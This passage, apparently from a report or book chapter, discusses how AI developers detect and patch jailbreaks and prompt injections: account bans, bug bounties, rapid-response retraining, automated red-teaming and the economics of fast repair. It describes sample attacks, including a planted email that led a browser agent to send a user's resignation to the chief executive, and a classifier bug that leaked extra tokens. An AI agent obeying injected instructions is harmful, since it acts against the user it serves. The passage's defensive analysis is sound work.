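$$\frac{0.0025}{0.0025+0.9975\times0.05}\approx 4.8\%$$

so the attacker would need about 21 accounts on average. Without bans, a patient attacker would eventually succeed with one. How much this helps depends on how hard it is to open a new account.

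OpenAI reviews accounts that reach certain risk thresholds and can restrict or ban them. It has also trained Astra to refuse more when the system flags a user as potentially high-risk, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic decided to keep all traffic for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. Some businesses need more privacy than this allows. Eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 without this retention until Anthropic introduces a system that stores the data under the customers' control.

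Bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report failures, can uncover problems unrelated to a classifier's judgement. In the bounty on Anthropic's prototype classifiers, one apparent universal jailbreak worked because a programming error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged the answer. Anthropic opened another programme for Fable 5 in the summer of 2026, this time for cybersecurity jailbreaks.

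The developer then has to fix the reported problem. Peng and colleagues proposed in 2024 that developers retrain their safeguards on a few examples of each new attack. This approach, known as rapid response, aims to block the whole family of similar attacks before many people learn of it. Anthropic did something similar when it trained a classifier to block the technique from Amazon's report. That fix also caused more false positives, so a developer who keeps adding patches needs to keep checking the false-positive rate.

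OpenAI tries to find injection attacks before anyone reports them. For Atlas, it used reinforcement learning to train an attacker that practises each injection before submitting it, as the later GPT-Red also does. A simulator shows the attacker how the browser agent would reason and act in response. In one test, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

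OpenAI trains new versions of the agent against the attacks that work, and uses the records to improve its monitoring and other safeguards. In December 2025 it gave all Atlas users a version trained this way. It can also feed attacks by real outsiders into the same loop. Its own attacker has an advantage because it can see the agent's full reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show outsiders. In its post, OpenAI doesn't report how much the update reduced the success rate of new attacks, so the post is better evidence that the loop finds failures than that it prevents them.

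### Chasing known attacks or raising their cost

Critics of patching say that it fixes only the most recent attack. The new variants of the ring attack on KataGo support this criticism, as does AISI's expectation of finding more jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer can keep patching for a long time without learning how many attacks remain.

OpenAI accepts part of this criticism, writing that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is unlikely ever to be fully solved. It argues that each round of repairs makes the next attack harder. Vassilev, whose proof about guardrails also gives no reason to expect a permanent solution, recommends the same kind of continual updating.

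The reply is stronger if the repairs are fast. Suppose a jailbreak costs $2,400 to find. If it works for 100 days, it costs the attacker $24 a day, but if the developer blocks it after two days, it costs $1,200 a day, fifty times as much, even though finding a jailbreak is as easy as before. This assumes that the developer notices the attack, which is more likely when thousands of people use it than when one careful person does.

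There is some evidence that finding attacks is getting harder too, such as the 40-fold difference in expert effort mentioned earlier. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the source of that figure, also says the institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. Both findings are compatible with OpenAI's position, but they don't show how much of the extra effort came from patching, since the developers were also training better models and classifiers.

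Patching jailbreaks, like updating a web browser, is worthwhile because most attackers want an easy attack that keeps working, and a developer who repairs quickly can deny them one. But a long list of repaired jailbreaks is poor evidence that the next one will be hard to find. To measure that, the developer has to give new attackers the same fixed budget after each repair and check whether they need more of it to find a jailbreak.

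### When repair comes too late

Developers can rely on repair only when the damage done before it is small compared with everything at stake, as in Christiano's low-stakes setting. A leaked discount code easily meets this condition. But if a single answer could give someone the missing step for a weapon that kills thousands of people, blocking that answer the next day won't help. For such failures, the developer has to rely on precautions taken beforehand, which may mean a very wide safety margin, access only for verified users or not releasing the model.

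Repair also fails once a developer has published a model's parameters. Anyone can then run a copy without the filters, outside the developer's monitoring, and keep using the old version after a new one comes out. The copy still has the refusals trained into the model, but users can retrain it to remove them. A company that keeps its parameters private can face the same problem indirectly if competitors train models on its model's answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic warns that such models could reach the public without appropriate safeguards, so Fable 5's classifiers also send suspected distillation requests to the weaker model.
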